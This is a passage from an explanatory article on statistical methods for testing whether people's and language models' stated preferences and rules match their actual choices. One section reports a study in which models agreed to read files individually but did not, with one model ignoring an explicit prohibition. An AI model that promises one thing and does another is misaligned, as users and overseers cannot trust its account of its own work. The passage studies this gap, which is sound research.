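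However, the method can't cleanly separate the two causes. Each session's model is fitted to only 60 noisy choices, so two models of the same person will differ somewhat even if the person's policy stays the same. For this reason alone, people with noisier answers will tend to have less stable models, which may partly explain why the two measures correlated at 0.65. A tester could check this by simulating respondents whose policies never change, adding the measured amount of noise, and seeing how much their fitted models vary. Keswani and colleagues conclude that one can't tell from choices alone why a particular person changed.

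Their results also show that people who answer consistently don't necessarily describe accurately what influenced their answers. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings were furthest from the fitted weights among the people with the most stable answers, who relied on few features but named more. The difference was borderline significant, and it disappeared when the researchers used rankings instead of ratings.

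### Ratings and weights

Percent agreement is too strict for ratings, because it treats a change from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale the same as a change from 1 to 7. The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, takes the size of the change into account. In its simplest form it is

ICC = between-item variance / (between-item variance + within-item variance)

where the within-item variance is the variation among repeated ratings of the same item. An ordinary correlation can miss some inconsistency. If a renter's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the renter scores every flat exactly one point higher the second time, the ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, but the ICC is only 0.6.

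The ICC depends on how varied the items are as well as on how noisy the respondent is. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had language models fill in a Lithuanian workplace survey as if they were particular employees. The models used less of the response scale than real employees did. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers was 0.79 points for models and 1.19 for people. With those spreads, a noise variance of 0.25 in both groups would give an ICC of about 0.60 for the models and 0.82 for the people. A tester should therefore report the within-item variance next to the ICC.

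A tester can measure the consistency of stated weights by asking for them twice and correlating the two sets. This gives their *test-retest reliability*, the agreement or correlation between results when the same respondents are measured twice in the same way. Revealed weights come from fitting a model to many choices, so the tester can instead split the choices into two halves, fit the model to each half, and correlate the resulting weights to get their *split-half reliability*.

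Each half contains only half the choices, so its weights are noisier than the full set's. The *Spearman-Brown formula* estimates the reliability of the full set from the correlation r between the halves:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.70, the full set's estimated reliability is 1.40 / 1.70, or 0.82. The formula works because adding the two halves doubles the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. For a measure k times as long, the general formula is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

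The formula assumes that both halves measure the same thing equally well, which is only roughly true of fitted weights. Comparing the first half of a session with the second would mix in fatigue and drift, so it is better to split the choices at random many times and average the results. Split-half reliability doesn't capture changes of mind between sessions, because all the choices come from the same session.

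Averaging over many items can make an erratic respondent look very reliable. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), models gave the same answer to a repeated question only 70.5% of the time, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.55. But for a different set of 35 questions that each appeared in two questionnaires, the models' average scores correlated at 0.915. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) likewise reports correlations of at least 0.965 between runs. These two high correlations are based on scores averaged over many answers, so they don't show how often a model changes a single choice between two flats.

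### A noise floor for stated probabilities

Repeats also provide a *noise floor*, which is how much answers change when nothing relevant has changed. Yamin and colleagues needed one to test whether small language models kept their beliefs steady. They gave a model some evidence, such as a student's exam record, asked five times for the probability that the student would drop out, and averaged the answers. In a fresh context, they showed the same evidence along with the costs of intervening and of not intervening, and asked for the probability again. The costs have no bearing on whether the student will drop out, so a coherent model's estimate shouldn't change.

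At the temperature of 0.7 that the researchers used, it would move a little anyway. If the noise is roughly normal, the average absolute change from noise alone is

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

where σ_C is the standard deviation of repeated estimates with the costs shown, and σ_A is the same without them. Dividing by five reflects the averaging. To estimate σ_C, the researchers ran 200 prompts a second time with a different seed and measured how far apart the paired answers were.

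Suppose σ_C is 0.08 and σ_A is 0.10. The floor is then 0.80 × √(0.0064 + 0.002), or about 0.073, so a model with perfectly steady beliefs would still appear to shift by about 7 percentage points. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so if the observed average shift is 0.20, the excess over the floor is √(0.20² − 0.073²), or 0.186. Subtracting the floor directly would give 0.127, which is too low.

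When Yamin and colleagues did this for models that answered directly, without reasoning first, the excess was between 0.16 and 0.24 before any extra training, so the costs had clearly affected the stated probabilities. The exact figures are less certain because about half of the paired direct answers were identical, which normally distributed noise would not produce. The researchers therefore treat the floor as a reference point and don't claim that removing it recovers the true shift.

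### GPT-4o and the invented words

Some published consistency figures are hard to interpret because the repeats may not have been identical. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real Italian word. One question offered "enfi" and "mavinchi" as matches for "alcolismo" (alcoholism). Each model answered the 50 questions three times. With a plain prompt at temperature 0, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on 32% of the questions.

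Three coin flips all match with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on 16 of 50 questions (32%). Coin flips would average 12.5 and would produce 16 or more about one time in six, so the result is compatible with pure guessing. When three repeats of a two-option question aren't unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree, so GPT-4o's disagreement rate between pairs of repeats is 2/3 × (1 − 0.32), or 45%.

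This may not be GPT-4o's disagreement rate on identical prompts. Chen and colleagues reshuffled the list of questions before each run, and they do not state whether the two options also changed sides or whether the questions shared a conversation. Results from another model, Minerva-7B, suggest that something in the input did change. Chen and colleagues ran it on their own computers with greedy decoding, which should give nearly identical answers to identical prompts, but it gave the same answer in every run on only 49% to 58% of the questions.

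If the options did change sides at random, a model that always chose the one on the left would be unanimous on about 25% of the questions, the same as a model that chose at random. GPT-4o's 32% could come from random variation, a preference for one side, or both. Running the same prompts again without reshuffling anything would help separate these explanations. The invented words also have no established meaning, so many of the questions were probably near-ties, and GPT-4o might be much more consistent when choosing between flats.

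The study can't show whether people are more consistent than GPT-4o on this task, because each of the 60 Italian speakers answered each question only once. Chen and colleagues did calculate a split-half reliability of 0.85 for the human answers, but this compares the average answers of two halves of the group and doesn't measure how often the same person would choose the same word again. Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards from 60 people to one gives a reliability of only about 0.08, so one person's choices predict very little about another's.

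## Estimating real violations of yes-or-no rules

Asking every question twice shows how often a respondent's answers conflict with its stated rule and how often its two answers to the same question differ. The *true-and-error model* uses these two rates to estimate how often the respondent would break the rule if it made no random errors.

Psychologists developed the model to study choices between gambles. Michael Birnbaum, in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (2013), traces it to Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who in 1971 wanted to know whether people who valued lotteries inconsistently had really reversed their preferences or had only made errors. Some later researchers assumed that people err equally often on every problem. Birnbaum dropped this assumption in 2004. He presented each problem more than once in a session and estimated its error rate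 from how often people changed their choices.

### Deriving the formulas

The simplest version assumes that the respondent has one underlying answer to each item, which stays the same for both repeats. It also assumes that the error rate, e, is below one half and is the same for every item and both kinds of answer, and that errors on the two repeats are independent.

Two answers to the same item then disagree only when exactly one of them is a slip. The chance of slipping the first time but not the second is e(1 − e), and the chance of the reverse is the same, so the disagreement rate is

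D = 2e(1 − e).

An answer can conflict with the stated rule in two ways. The underlying answer may conflict with the rule and the respondent gives it correctly, which has probability p(1 − e). Or the underlying answer may follow the rule and the respondent slips, which has probability (1 − p)e. Adding these gives the apparent violation rate:

V = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e).

The equation for D contains only e, so we can solve it first and put the result into the equation for V:

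e = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2

p = (V − e) / (1 − 2e)

The equation for D has a second solution, but it is above one half, which would mean that the respondent usually gives the opposite of its underlying answer.

For the people choosing flats, V and D are both 18%. √(1 − 2D) is √0.64, or 0.8, so e is 10% and p is (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.8, which is also 10%. For the model, V is 12% and D is 2%. √(1 − 2D) is √0.96, or about 0.98, so e is about 1% and p is about 0.11 / 0.98, or 11.2%.

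| | V | D | Error rate (e) | True violation share (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18% | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| Model | 12% | 2% | 1% | 11.2% |

The model has a lower apparent violation rate than people but a higher true violation share. It broke the rule both times on 11% of pairs, compared with 9% for people. People had more violations overall because they broke the rule just once on another 18% of pairs, compared with 2% for the model, and most of those single violations were slips. The gap of 1.2 percentage points in true violation share could still be due to chance if there were few pairs.

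Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, applied the same formulas to the answers of 220 students. In one problem, students chose between a certain $8 and a gamble with equal chances of $10, $9 and $8. The gamble can't pay less than $8 and usually pays more, yet students chose the certain $8 in 25% of their answers. Each student saw the problem twice; 34 chose the certain $8 both times and 41 switched. The formulas give an error rate of 10% and a true violation share of 18%, so slips explain only some of the bad choices. Most of the rest came from 89 students who usually took the safer option in other problems too. Their estimated true violation share was 45%, compared with 3% for everyone else.

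### When some items are noisier than others

Birnbaum fits the model to one problem at a time, using answers from many people, so each problem can have its own error rate. A faithfulness test often pools many items, which assumes that a respondent makes errors equally often on all of them. That assumption is unlikely to hold if errors cluster near ties.

Suppose people never slip on half of the pairs and slip 20% of the time on the other half. Their average error rate is still 10%, and their true violation share is 10% in both halves. V is still 18%, but D is now 16%, the average of 0% and 32%. The formulas then give an error rate of 8.8% and a true violation share of 11.2%. People now appear to break the rule as often as the model, so the reversal disappears even though their true violation share is still 10%.

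The formulas go wrong when error rates are uneven because disagreement doesn't rise in proportion to the error rate. Doubling the error rate from 10% to 20% raises disagreement from 18% to only 32%, since two wrong answers to the same yes-or-no question match. Uneven error rates therefore produce less disagreement than even ones with the same average, so the tester underestimates the noise and counts too many violations as real.

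The estimate can also be too low if most real violations are on the noisy pairs. The true violation share is 10% in every row below.

| Where the real violations are | V | D | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 18% | 16% | 11.2% |
| Only on the noisy pairs | 16% | 16% | 8.8% |
| Only on the error-free pairs | 20% | 16% | 13.6% |

Any of these patterns could occur. A renter who claims a limit of 45 minutes but actually uses 35 will slip often on 36-minute flats and rarely on 44-minute ones, so only some of the real violations will be on noisy pairs.

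A tester can reduce this error by dividing the pairs into groups with similar error rates and applying the formulas to each group. In the evenly spread case, the noisy half has a V of 26% and a D of 32%, which give an e of 20% and a p of 10%. The error-free half has a V of 10% and a D of 0%, so its p is also 10%. The tester should form the groups from something known in advance, such as how close the commute is to the limit. Grouping pairs by whether the two answers agreed would fail because D would be 100% in the group that disagreed, and the formulas have no solution when D exceeds 50%.

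Error rates also differ between respondents. Birnbaum reports that an earlier study of gambling choices rejected the assumption that everyone errs equally often. If each person has answered enough pairs, the tester can estimate p for each person and average the estimates.

### When slips favour one answer

The respondent may also make mistakes more often in one direction. A renter who sees the rent first might choose the cheaper flat by mistake more often than the expensive one. Birnbaum shows how much this can matter with invented data for 100 people who choose twice between a better gamble and a worse one. Of these, 65 choose the better gamble both times, 15 choose the worse one both times, and 10 switch in each direction. With one error rate, the formulas give a true violation share of 17.7%. With a separate error rate for each direction, any share from about 15% to 35% fits the data perfectly.

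Even then, the data rule out a true violation share of zero. If all the violations were independent slips, people would choose the worse gamble twice about 6% of the time (0.25²), but in the example they do so 15% of the time. If instead 64 people had chosen the better gamble twice, 4 had chosen the worse one twice, and 16 had switched in each direction, a 20% error rate could explain every violation.

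### What more repeats add

The formulas use two numbers, V and D, to estimate two unknowns, so V and D can't also test the model's assumptions. Recording which answer came first allows one check. If people slip independently and don't change their minds, they should switch from following the rule to breaking it about as often as the reverse. Birnbaum's model would fail this check if 20 people switched in one direction and 5 in the other, which might happen if they learned or tired during the session. But passing doesn't show that every item has the same error rate, because uneven error rates would still produce about equal numbers of switches in the two directions.

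A third repeat can reveal uneven error rates. In the example where half the pairs are noisy and real violations are spread evenly, people would break the rule exactly twice out of three times on 6.2% of pairs. With a single error rate that gives the same V and D, the figure would be 4.3%. The difference is only about two pairs for one person tested on 100 pairs, which could easily be chance, but for 50 such people it is 312 pairs against 216. Three repeats are also just enough to estimate a separate error rate for each direction, and a fourth lets the tester check the result.

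With a language model, the tester can often take enough samples to avoid the formulas. If the model answers each pair 21 times, the tester can treat the majority answer as the underlying one and count how many majority answers break the rule. The majority would be wrong on only about one pair in 1,000 if the error rate were 20%, but on about a third of pairs if it were 45%, so nearly tied pairs remain uncertain.

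More repeats don't help if people remember their earlier answers. Suppose the people choosing flats copy their first answer from memory on half of the pairs. V stays at 18%, but D falls from 18% to 9%. The formulas then give an error rate of 4.7% and a true violation share of 14.7%, because copied slips count as real violations. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* deals with a similar problem. Participants planned a bet and made the final decision moments later, so the model includes a probability that someone simply repeats the plan.

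### Preferences that seem to go in circles

Models of error have changed conclusions about whether people's preferences are *transitive*, meaning that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. In these tests the experimenter supplies the rule instead of asking for one, but noise can still produce apparent violations. Noise is a bigger problem here because the rule involves three choices, and one slip can be enough to break it. Someone who always ranks X above Y and Y above Z, but slips at random on 10% of choices, will choose in a circle (such as X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X) 9% of the time.

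In the brain-imaging study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) had 30 people choose between five lotteries, two at a time. Each of the ten pairs came up 20 times. Using their own index, the researchers classified 18 people as intransitive. In a commentary of the same title, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed the choices with models that allow for variation, comparing transitive models with ones that permit intransitive preferences. One transitive model assumes that a person's ranking of the lotteries can change from choice to choice, but that they always choose according to their current ranking. Another assumes a fixed ranking and occasional errors.

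A model that permits intransitivity fitted best for only 7 of the 30 people. A transitive model fitted best for 14, and the evidence was too weak to classify the other 9. Of the 18 people whom the original study had called intransitive, the reanalysis classified 6 as intransitive and 3 as transitive, and left 9 undecided. Both transitive models fitted very poorly for two of these nine, so the reanalysis doesn't rule out intransitivity for them. It also showed that the index was a poor guide to intransitivity. There was strong evidence against transitivity for one person who barely crossed the index's threshold, while a transitive model fitted well for another person with a much higher score.

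Earlier studies had found that people with damage to a part of the brain involved in judging value often make circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. This might mean that they have no coherent preferences. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested 13 people with this damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Each choice was between two artworks, two chocolate bars or two gambles. Some pairs appeared once, to count circular choices, and others appeared 15 times, to measure how much preferences varied.

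On the pairs shown once, 9.9% of choices by the people with this damage were circular, compared with 5.7% for healthy people. But when pairs were repeated, the choices of people with the damage didn't significantly violate a transitive model in any of 39 tests, one for each person and type of item. Healthy people's choices did in 5 of 60 tests. Yu and colleagues conclude that the damage makes preferences less stable but doesn't make them intransitive.

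Their test has a weakness that Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, illustrates. It uses only the percentage of times that someone chose each option in a pair. The percentages for any three options must satisfy a condition called the triangle inequality:

1 ≤ P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) + P(Z over X) ≤ 2.

Suppose someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X a third of the time, has the opposite circular preferences another third, and ranks X above Y above Z the rest of the time. The probabilities of preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. They add up to 1.67, which passes the test, although the person's preferences are circular two thirds of the time. A transitive person can also fail the test. If someone always ranks X above Y above Z but slips 10% of the time when choosing between X and Y, 10% between Y and Z, and 30% between X and Z, the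 total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which fails.

Yu and colleagues used five options, which makes the test stricter, and only 5% of all possible sets of percentages pass it. A pass is therefore good evidence that a transitive model can describe the choices, but it doesn't rule out mixtures like Birnbaum's. To detect such mixtures, a tester has to look at which answers occur together in the same session.

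Birnbaum did this with 22 people who answered each problem 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least some of the time, and 14 changed their true preferences during the study. In the later study of 220 students, the estimated share of intransitive preferences was only about 3%, whether the model used one error rate per problem or two. Researchers still disagree about the methods, and Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) object in *Reply* that Birnbaum's earlier tests for changing preferences had unknown false-positive rates.

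### Noise that pushes answers one way

Slips can make people choose in one circular direction more often than the other, a difference some researchers took as evidence of a real pattern. A person who ranks X above Y above Z and slips on 10% of choices will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X in 8.1% of cases, because this takes only one slip. The opposite circle takes two slips and occurs in 0.9% of cases.

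Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, use the same idea to explain well-known biases in how people judge probabilities. In their *probability-theory-plus-noise* model, a person estimates how likely an event is by recalling past episodes and counting those in which it happened. The person misreads each episode with probability d. If the error-free estimate is P, the average estimate is

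P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = d + P(1 − 2d).

This has the same form as the equation for V, with d in place of e and P in place of p. If d is 10%, an event that should get 5% gets 14% on average, one that should get 95% gets 86%, and one that should get 50% still gets 50%. Random errors therefore pull estimates towards 50%, and averaging more answers doesn't remove the effect.

They can also make the parts of something seem more likely in total than the whole. If four outcomes are equally likely and exactly one must happen, a person with a d of 10% will give each outcome 30% on average, for a total of 120%. The same person will say 90% on average when asked how likely it is that one of the four will happen.

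In some calculations, however, the errors cancel. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

Suppose the error-free probabilities are 60% for rain, 50% for cold, 30% for both and 80% for at least one. With a d of 10%, the average estimates are 58%, 50%, 34% and 74%. All but the estimate for cold are wrong, but each side of the equation still adds up to 108%. When the two sides have different numbers of terms, the errors don't cancel. For example, the probability of rain plus the probability of cold without rain should equal the probability of at least one. The average estimates for the first two are 58% and 26%, which add up to 84%, while the average estimate for at least one is 74%. The difference is 10 percentage points, which equals d.

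In two experiments, Costello and Watts found that people's estimates came very close to satisfying the balanced equation on average, even though the individual estimates were biased. Calculations with one unbalanced term all showed about the same bias, as the model predicts. They argue that someone using rough shortcuts instead of probability theory would have no reason to make errors that cancel so closely.

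The noise model isn't the only one that predicts this pattern. A person who answered 50% to every question would also satisfy the balanced equation and fail the unbalanced ones, without any noise. More realistically, people might start from a cautious prior guess and adjust it after recalling a few examples, as in the *Bayesian Sampler* model. This model also pulls estimates towards the middle, and its average estimates can match those of the noise model exactly.

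Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested these equations on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA-2. They asked the models for the probabilities of the events in 24 pairs, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and of combinations of those events. The models' answers deviated from probability theory in the same way that people's do. Balanced equations came out close to correct, and errors grew as the equations became more unbalanced. Larger models made smaller errors.

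Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. Answers varied most when their average was near 50%, as people's answers do. In Costello and Watts's original model, in which a person checks every stored episode, answers would vary equally for all events. A version in which the person recalls only a sample of episodes would produce the observed pattern, as would the Bayesian Sampler. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because of theoretical similarities between Bayesian inference and the way language models predict text, but they acknowledge that their data can't distinguish the two explanations.

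For a faithfulness test, this matters most when respondents state numbers. If a model's stated rule is to report its best estimate of a probability, but its answers lean towards 50%, the lean could come from noise or from a fixed tendency to hedge. Repeating the questions would show how much the answers vary, but averaging the repeats would not remove the lean under either explanation.

### Violations that noise can't explain

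Sometimes a respondent breaks a rule so consistently that no correction for noise is necessary. Two of the 22 people in Birnbaum's earlier experiment chose a plainly worse gamble 60 times out of 60. They were almost perfectly consistent on 720 other trials, so they weren't being careless. Birnbaum suspects they had learned to look for the safer option without comparing the prizes.

Shin (2026) reports a similarly consistent failure in language models in *The Compliance Gap*. Shin asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to check sets of 50 files, and gave them tools for reading the files one at a time or in a batch. Shin then used a log of the tools each model used to compare what the models promised with what they did. In the default condition, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all 10 runs to read the files individually, but did not read them that way in any run.

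If we treat the promise as the stated rule, V is 100% and D is 0%, so the formulas give an error rate of 0% and a true violation share of 100%. Slips are not a plausible explanation, because if the model's underlying response had been to keep its promise, it would have slipped less than half the time, and the chance of ten slips in a row would have been less than 1 in 1,000. The other five models also failed to read the files individually in every default run. None of a separate set of 45 runs at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 complied either.

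The result depends heavily on the wording of the request. Shin summarises the default prompt as "check these files", which doesn't by itself forbid reading them in a batch. The model still broke its promise, but it may not have disobeyed the user. When the prompt explicitly prohibited batch reading, Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time, but GPT-4o never did. In another experiment, a single correction led to compliance in all 30 default runs.

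Shin attributes the gap to training that rewards models for what they write but not for what they do. As evidence, Shin notes that the models complied 97% of the time when asked to record a reason for each decision, which produces text a rater could reward, but only 4% of the time when asked to mask private data before analysing it. These tasks also differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't show that training caused the gap.

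## Correcting correlations between stated and revealed weights

The true-and-error formulas apply when each answer either follows a rule or breaks it. But many people would explain their choice of flat with weights, saying perhaps that rent counted for half of the decision and the commute for a third. A single choice can't break a rule like that, so the tester has to correlate the stated weights with the revealed ones and allow for the noise in both.

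### Recovering weights from choices

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, asked people to imagine buying a house. In each of 14 tasks, participants picked one of three homes, which differed in commuting time, size, mortgage, school quality, attractiveness and lot size. Each attribute had five possible levels. Afterwards, participants divided 100% among the six attributes to show how much their decisions had depended on each. They were asked to report on the choices they had just made, not on what mattered to them in general.

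To find the revealed weights, the researchers used a statistical model that gives each person a score, called a utility, for every level of every attribute. It looks for utilities that make the person's choices likely. Fourteen choices are too few to settle 30 utilities, so the model also draws on the other participants' choices, which pulls each person's results towards the group average. An attribute's weight is then

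weight = 100 × (utility of its best level − utility of its worst level) / (sum of these differences over all attributes).

If moving from the worst commute to the best adds 3 units of utility, and the same differences for all six attributes add up to 12, the commute has a weight of 25%. This weight depends on the levels the tester chose. For the same buyer, it would be much smaller if every commute took between 20 and 25 minutes.

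The weights must add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others, which can create misleading correlations. Cash and Oppenheimer therefore took the logarithm of each weight and subtracted the average of that person's six logarithms. They then correlated the stated and revealed weights across people, one attribute at a time, and averaged the six results. This shows whether people who gave the commute more weight than others did also reported giving it more weight. Morris and colleagues instead correlated each person's stated and revealed weights across attributes. Knowing that price matters to nearly everyone can raise a person's correlation on this measure, so the two kinds of correlation aren't comparable.

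### Spearman's correction

The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for noisy correlations in 1904. It treats every measurement as a true score plus an error:

X = T_X + E_X

Y = T_Y + E_Y

Here X is a person's stated weight for one attribute and Y is the revealed weight. The correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. When a stated weight is too high, the revealed weight is then just as likely to be too low as too high, so on average the errors don't change the covariance:

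Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T_X, T_Y).

They do add to the variances:

Var(X) = Var(T_X) + Var(E_X), and likewise for Y.

A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. Errors leave the top of this fraction alone and make the bottom larger, which lowers the correlation. The reliability of X, written r_XX, is the share of its variance that comes from true scores, Var(T_X) / Var(X). If ρ is the correlation between the true scores, then

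r_XY = ρ × √(r_XX × r_YY)

and therefore

ρ = r_XY / √(r_XX × r_YY).

This division is called *disattenuation*. A measure's test-retest correlation estimates its reliability, because two measurements of the same person have the same true score but different errors.

Suppose people's true weights for the commute have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points in the stated weights and 10 in the revealed weights. The reliability is then 100/125, or 0.80, for the stated weights and 100/200, or 0.50, for the revealed weights. A true correlation of 0.80 will appear as 0.80 × √0.40, or 0.51. Recruiting more people won't bring the observed correlation closer to 0.80, as the early textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* pointed out. The tester would have to measure each person more precisely, for example by having everyone make more choices.

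### Home buyers on two days

Cash and Oppenheimer repeated the procedure 24 to 48 hours later with new sets of homes. Of the 272 people who completed the first session, 239 completed the second. Stated weights from the first session correlated at 0.76 with stated weights from the second, while revealed weights correlated at 0.47 between sessions. Within the first session, stated and revealed weights correlated at 0.54.

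The researchers did not disattenuate this correlation, but their figures are enough to do it:

0.54 / √(0.76 × 0.47) = 0.90.

Taken at face value, this means that people knew their own weights very well and that noise explains most of the gap between 0.54 and 1.

However, Cash and Oppenheimer also looked into why the revealed weights were so unreliable. Using each person's utilities from the first session, they worked out which homes that person would have chosen in the second session by applying the same preferences without error. The weights recovered from these imaginary choices correlated at 0.75 with the first session's weights. The researchers conclude that much of the unreliability came from people applying their preferences inconsistently, and that the method itself works fairly well. With 0.75 in place of 0.47, the corrected correlation is

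0.54 / √(0.76 × 0.75) = 0.72.

The choice between 0.90 and 0.72, both calculated from the published averages, depends on whether inconsistency counts as noise. If the stated weights are meant to describe someone's lasting preferences, lapses and passing moods are noise, and 0.90 is the better estimate. If they are meant to describe how the person chose, the inconsistency is part of the behaviour, and the correction should remove only the error from estimating weights from a few choices. The instructions asked about the choices people had just made, which favours the second reading. Cash and Oppenheimer add that inconsistency may result from poor self-knowledge. A buyer who doesn't know what they want may weigh the commute differently each time, and treating that as noise would remove part of what the tester wants to measure.

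Even on the second reading, 0.72 is probably too low. A reliability is the correlation between two noisy measurements, but the researchers' check treated the first session's weights as the true ones, so only the recovered weights contained error. The correlation between a true score and one noisy measurement is the square root of the reliability. If 0.75 is that kind of correlation, the reliability is 0.75², or about 0.56, and the corrected correlation rises to 0.83.

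These calculations use averages over six attributes whose reliabilities ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 for revealed weights and from 0.52 to 0.89 for stated ones. Correcting each attribute separately and then averaging would be better. Some people may also have remembered the percentages they gave the day before, which would make the stated weights look more reliable than they are and the correction too small.

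### Predicting the other day's choices

A more direct test is how well each set of weights predicts choices it wasn't based on. Revealed weights from the first session predicted 84% of the choices in the second, and stated weights from the first session predicted 82%. Revealed weights from the second session predicted 83% of the choices in the first, and stated weights predicted 81%. Guessing would get 33%, because there were three homes to choose from.

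Within a session, the revealed weights predicted 93% of choices and the stated weights 82% to 83%. Most of that advantage came from testing the revealed weights on the choices used to estimate them.

People may have described their weights less accurately than the small gap between sessions suggests. The stated weights were compared with revealed weights that were noisy, since they came from only 14 choices. Both predictions also relied on each person's order of preference among the levels of an attribute, such as whether they liked a medium-sized home more than a large one. The researchers had estimated that order from choices, so even the predictions from stated weights used some information from choices. Finally, many of these decisions are easy to predict with roughly correct weights, because one home is clearly better than the other two. Within a session, the stated and revealed weights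 predicted different choices in only 16% of tasks.

### Simulated people with perfect self-knowledge

In a second study, Cash and Oppenheimer allowed for measurement error in another way. They asked 825 people to choose between homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners. For each person, they then simulated a respondent who always chose according to that person's stated weights, and they recovered revealed weights from the simulated choices in the usual way.

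The simulated respondents who knew their weights perfectly still had correlations of only 0.59 to 0.65 between their stated and revealed weights, depending on the type of choice. The correlations were 0.48 to 0.51 for real people and about zero for respondents simulated to choose at random. The difference between real people and the perfect simulations was statistically significant only for homes. But the stated and revealed weights predicted different choices in 14% to 17% of tasks for real people and 6% to 7% for the perfect simulations, a significant difference for all four types of choice.

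The simulated respondents were always consistent, so people's inconsistency counts against them in this comparison, as it does in the figure of 0.72. The benchmark also varies with the design of the study. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), an earlier paper on choosing schools, the simulated respondents reached 0.77 to 0.79 across three studies, while real people reached 0.48 to 0.54. That paper used seven attributes and correlated the percentages without taking logarithms. A tester who used its benchmark for the home-buying study would judge the buyers too harshly.

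### Near-zero correlations between language models

The same formula can show that noise does not explain a low correlation. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of nonsense words in front of benchmark questions and measured how each model's accuracy changed. Overall accuracy usually changed very little, but some questions became much harder and others easier. To test whether the same questions were affected in different models, they correlated these changes for every pair of eight models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the average correlation was 0.00.

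Noise could have hidden a real similarity, because each change was calculated from only 20 answers with the extra words and 20 without. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured the split-half correlation of each model's changes, which ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 on MMLU-Pro. The Spearman-Brown formula converts the lowest correlation, 0.60, into a reliability of 0.75 for the full set.

Noise would therefore multiply a true correlation between two models by at least √(0.75 × 0.75), or 0.75. A true correlation of 0.30, for example, would still appear as 0.22 or more. The 95% confidence interval for the observed average ran from −0.02 to 0.02. Dividing the upper limit by 0.75 gives about 0.03, so the average true correlation could hardly be higher than that, and the models really were sensitive to different questions.

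The evidence is weaker on some other benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the split-half correlation was only 0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.26 for gpt-oss-120b. The Spearman-Brown adjustment raises these to reliabilities of 0.37 and 0.41. With reliabilities that low, a true correlation of 0.30 between the two models would appear as about 0.12.

These models didn't state any weights, but a tester can use the method the same way when a model's stated and revealed weights barely correlate. If both sets of weights are reliable, noise can't explain the low correlation.

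### Poor insight, poor measures or too few conversations

A correlation can also be low because the tester measured the wrong thing. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tries to separate this problem from limited self-insight and from noise. It uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity in an AI's responses, then talked to several language models and scored the responses. The paper tests whether people who said a quality mattered more to them also rewarded it more in their scores.

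The researchers measured each quality in three ways. The simplest used a single feature of the text, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words for factuality. The second combined twelve such features, weighted by how well they predicted what participants said about the responses. The third was other participants' average opinion of the model that wrote the response. For each measure, the researchers estimated how much more strongly, in points on a 100-point scale, people rewarded a quality they had rated as relatively more important.

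| Measure of the quality | Extra reward (rating points) |
|---|---|
| One text feature | 0.00 |
| Combination of text features | 0.33 |
| Other people's opinions of the model | 0.85 |

The first measure, a count of numbers and capitalised words, had almost no relationship with how factual people found a response. With only that measure, the researchers might have concluded that people don't know what they reward. Disattenuation can't fix this problem, because a computer gets the same count every time. The measure is therefore perfectly reliable, and the formula would make no correction for it.

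The third measure reflects more than a tendency to prefer good models. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu paired each stated priority with opinions about a different quality, such as safety with creativity, the average effect fell from 0.93 to −0.06. (The 0.93 comes from testing this measure without the other two.) Noise may still explain part of the difference between the measures, since averaging many people's opinions removes random error. The researchers accept this, and they also don't rule out limited self-insight.

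The researchers also tried to estimate how much each person rewarded particular text features, such as length, but most people had only about six conversations, which was too few to measure one person's preferences. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets correlated at just 0.021 on average. Correlations this low can occur even when people have stable preferences. The researchers simulated people with stable preferences and the same number of conversations. When the preferences differed between people by as much as a statistical model of the real data suggested, the split-half correlations were still only 0.006 to 0.044. That model also found clear evidence of stable differences between people for length and several other features.

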